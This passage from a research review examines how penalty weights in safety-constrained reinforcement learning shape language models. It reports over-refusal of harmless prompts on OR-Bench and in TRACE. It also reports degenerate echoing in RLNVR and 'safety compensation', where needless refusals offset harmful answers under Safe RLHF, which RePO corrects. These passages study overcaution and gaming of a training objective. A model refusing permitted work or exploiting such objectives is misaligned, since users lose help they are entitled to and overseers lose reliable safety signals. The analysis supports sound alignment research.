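| Personality traits | OR-Bench, hard set | 53% | 66% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | OR-Bench, hard set | 26.2% | 39.9% |
| *UpSafe°C* | OR-Bench, hard set | 26.2% | 30.1% |

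The last two rows count only full refusals. The *TRACE* results show most clearly that a stronger penalty can lead to more refusals. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by 35 percentage points from the smallest radius to the largest, while the average attack success rate fell by only 8. But the radius is neither a Lagrange multiplier nor a pessimism coefficient, and the measurements cover one model.

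*TherapyGym* (2026) tests different fixed weights on a therapy chatbot's safety violations, and this weight is closer to λ. The violation rate was 0.43 with no penalty and 0.13 at the chosen weight of 0.1. Weights of 0.2 and 1 often made the total reward negative early on and destabilised training. This links a large penalty weight to failed learning, though not to refusals.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) does link refusals to how the reward terms are weighted. It trains a model that reads images and text, with a reward for safe answers and a penalty for refusing prompts known to be harmless. When the two terms had about equal weight, the model swung between over-refusal and unsafe answers. According to the paper, it was essential to give the safety reward a much larger weight. The penalty for needless refusals stayed in place, so training still discouraged the model from refusing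 everything.

*RLNVR* (2025) describes the closest language-model parallel to a paralysed robot, though its penalties were for repetition and similar faults, not harm. Together, the penalties outweighed the reward, so the model learned to echo simple text, such as its own prompt, because that was the safest output. The remedy was to cut the penalties by 60% to 75%.

### One average, two kinds of error

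A constraint on average cost allows very safe answers to offset harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a budget of 0, although the second answer is harmful. If the first answer is a needless refusal, the model has made two mistakes and still satisfies the constraint. Lowering the budget doesn't determine which mistake the model corrects, and refusing more harmless prompts may be the easier way to comply.

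Peng and colleagues found that after Safe RLHF training, Llama3.2-3B had an average cost of −6.9, well within the budget, but 23% of its answers still scored as unsafe. Its average reward also fell by 1.2, which is consistent with overly restrictive answers but doesn't prove they were the cause.

Their method, RePO, penalizes only unsafe answers by replacing each cost C with max(0, C), so a refusal's negative cost can't offset harm in other answers. On the same model, this cut the share of unsafe answers to 8.5% and left the average reward slightly above its starting value.

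However, RePO is more vulnerable to a cost model that overestimates harm. Its penalty weight grows by a multiple of the average max(0, C) and never falls, so even a few safe answers that always score above zero keep raising it. Peng and colleagues cap the weight to keep it from growing too fast. With such a cost model, the weight would end up at the cap, and safe answers with alarming words would be penalized at that maximum weight.
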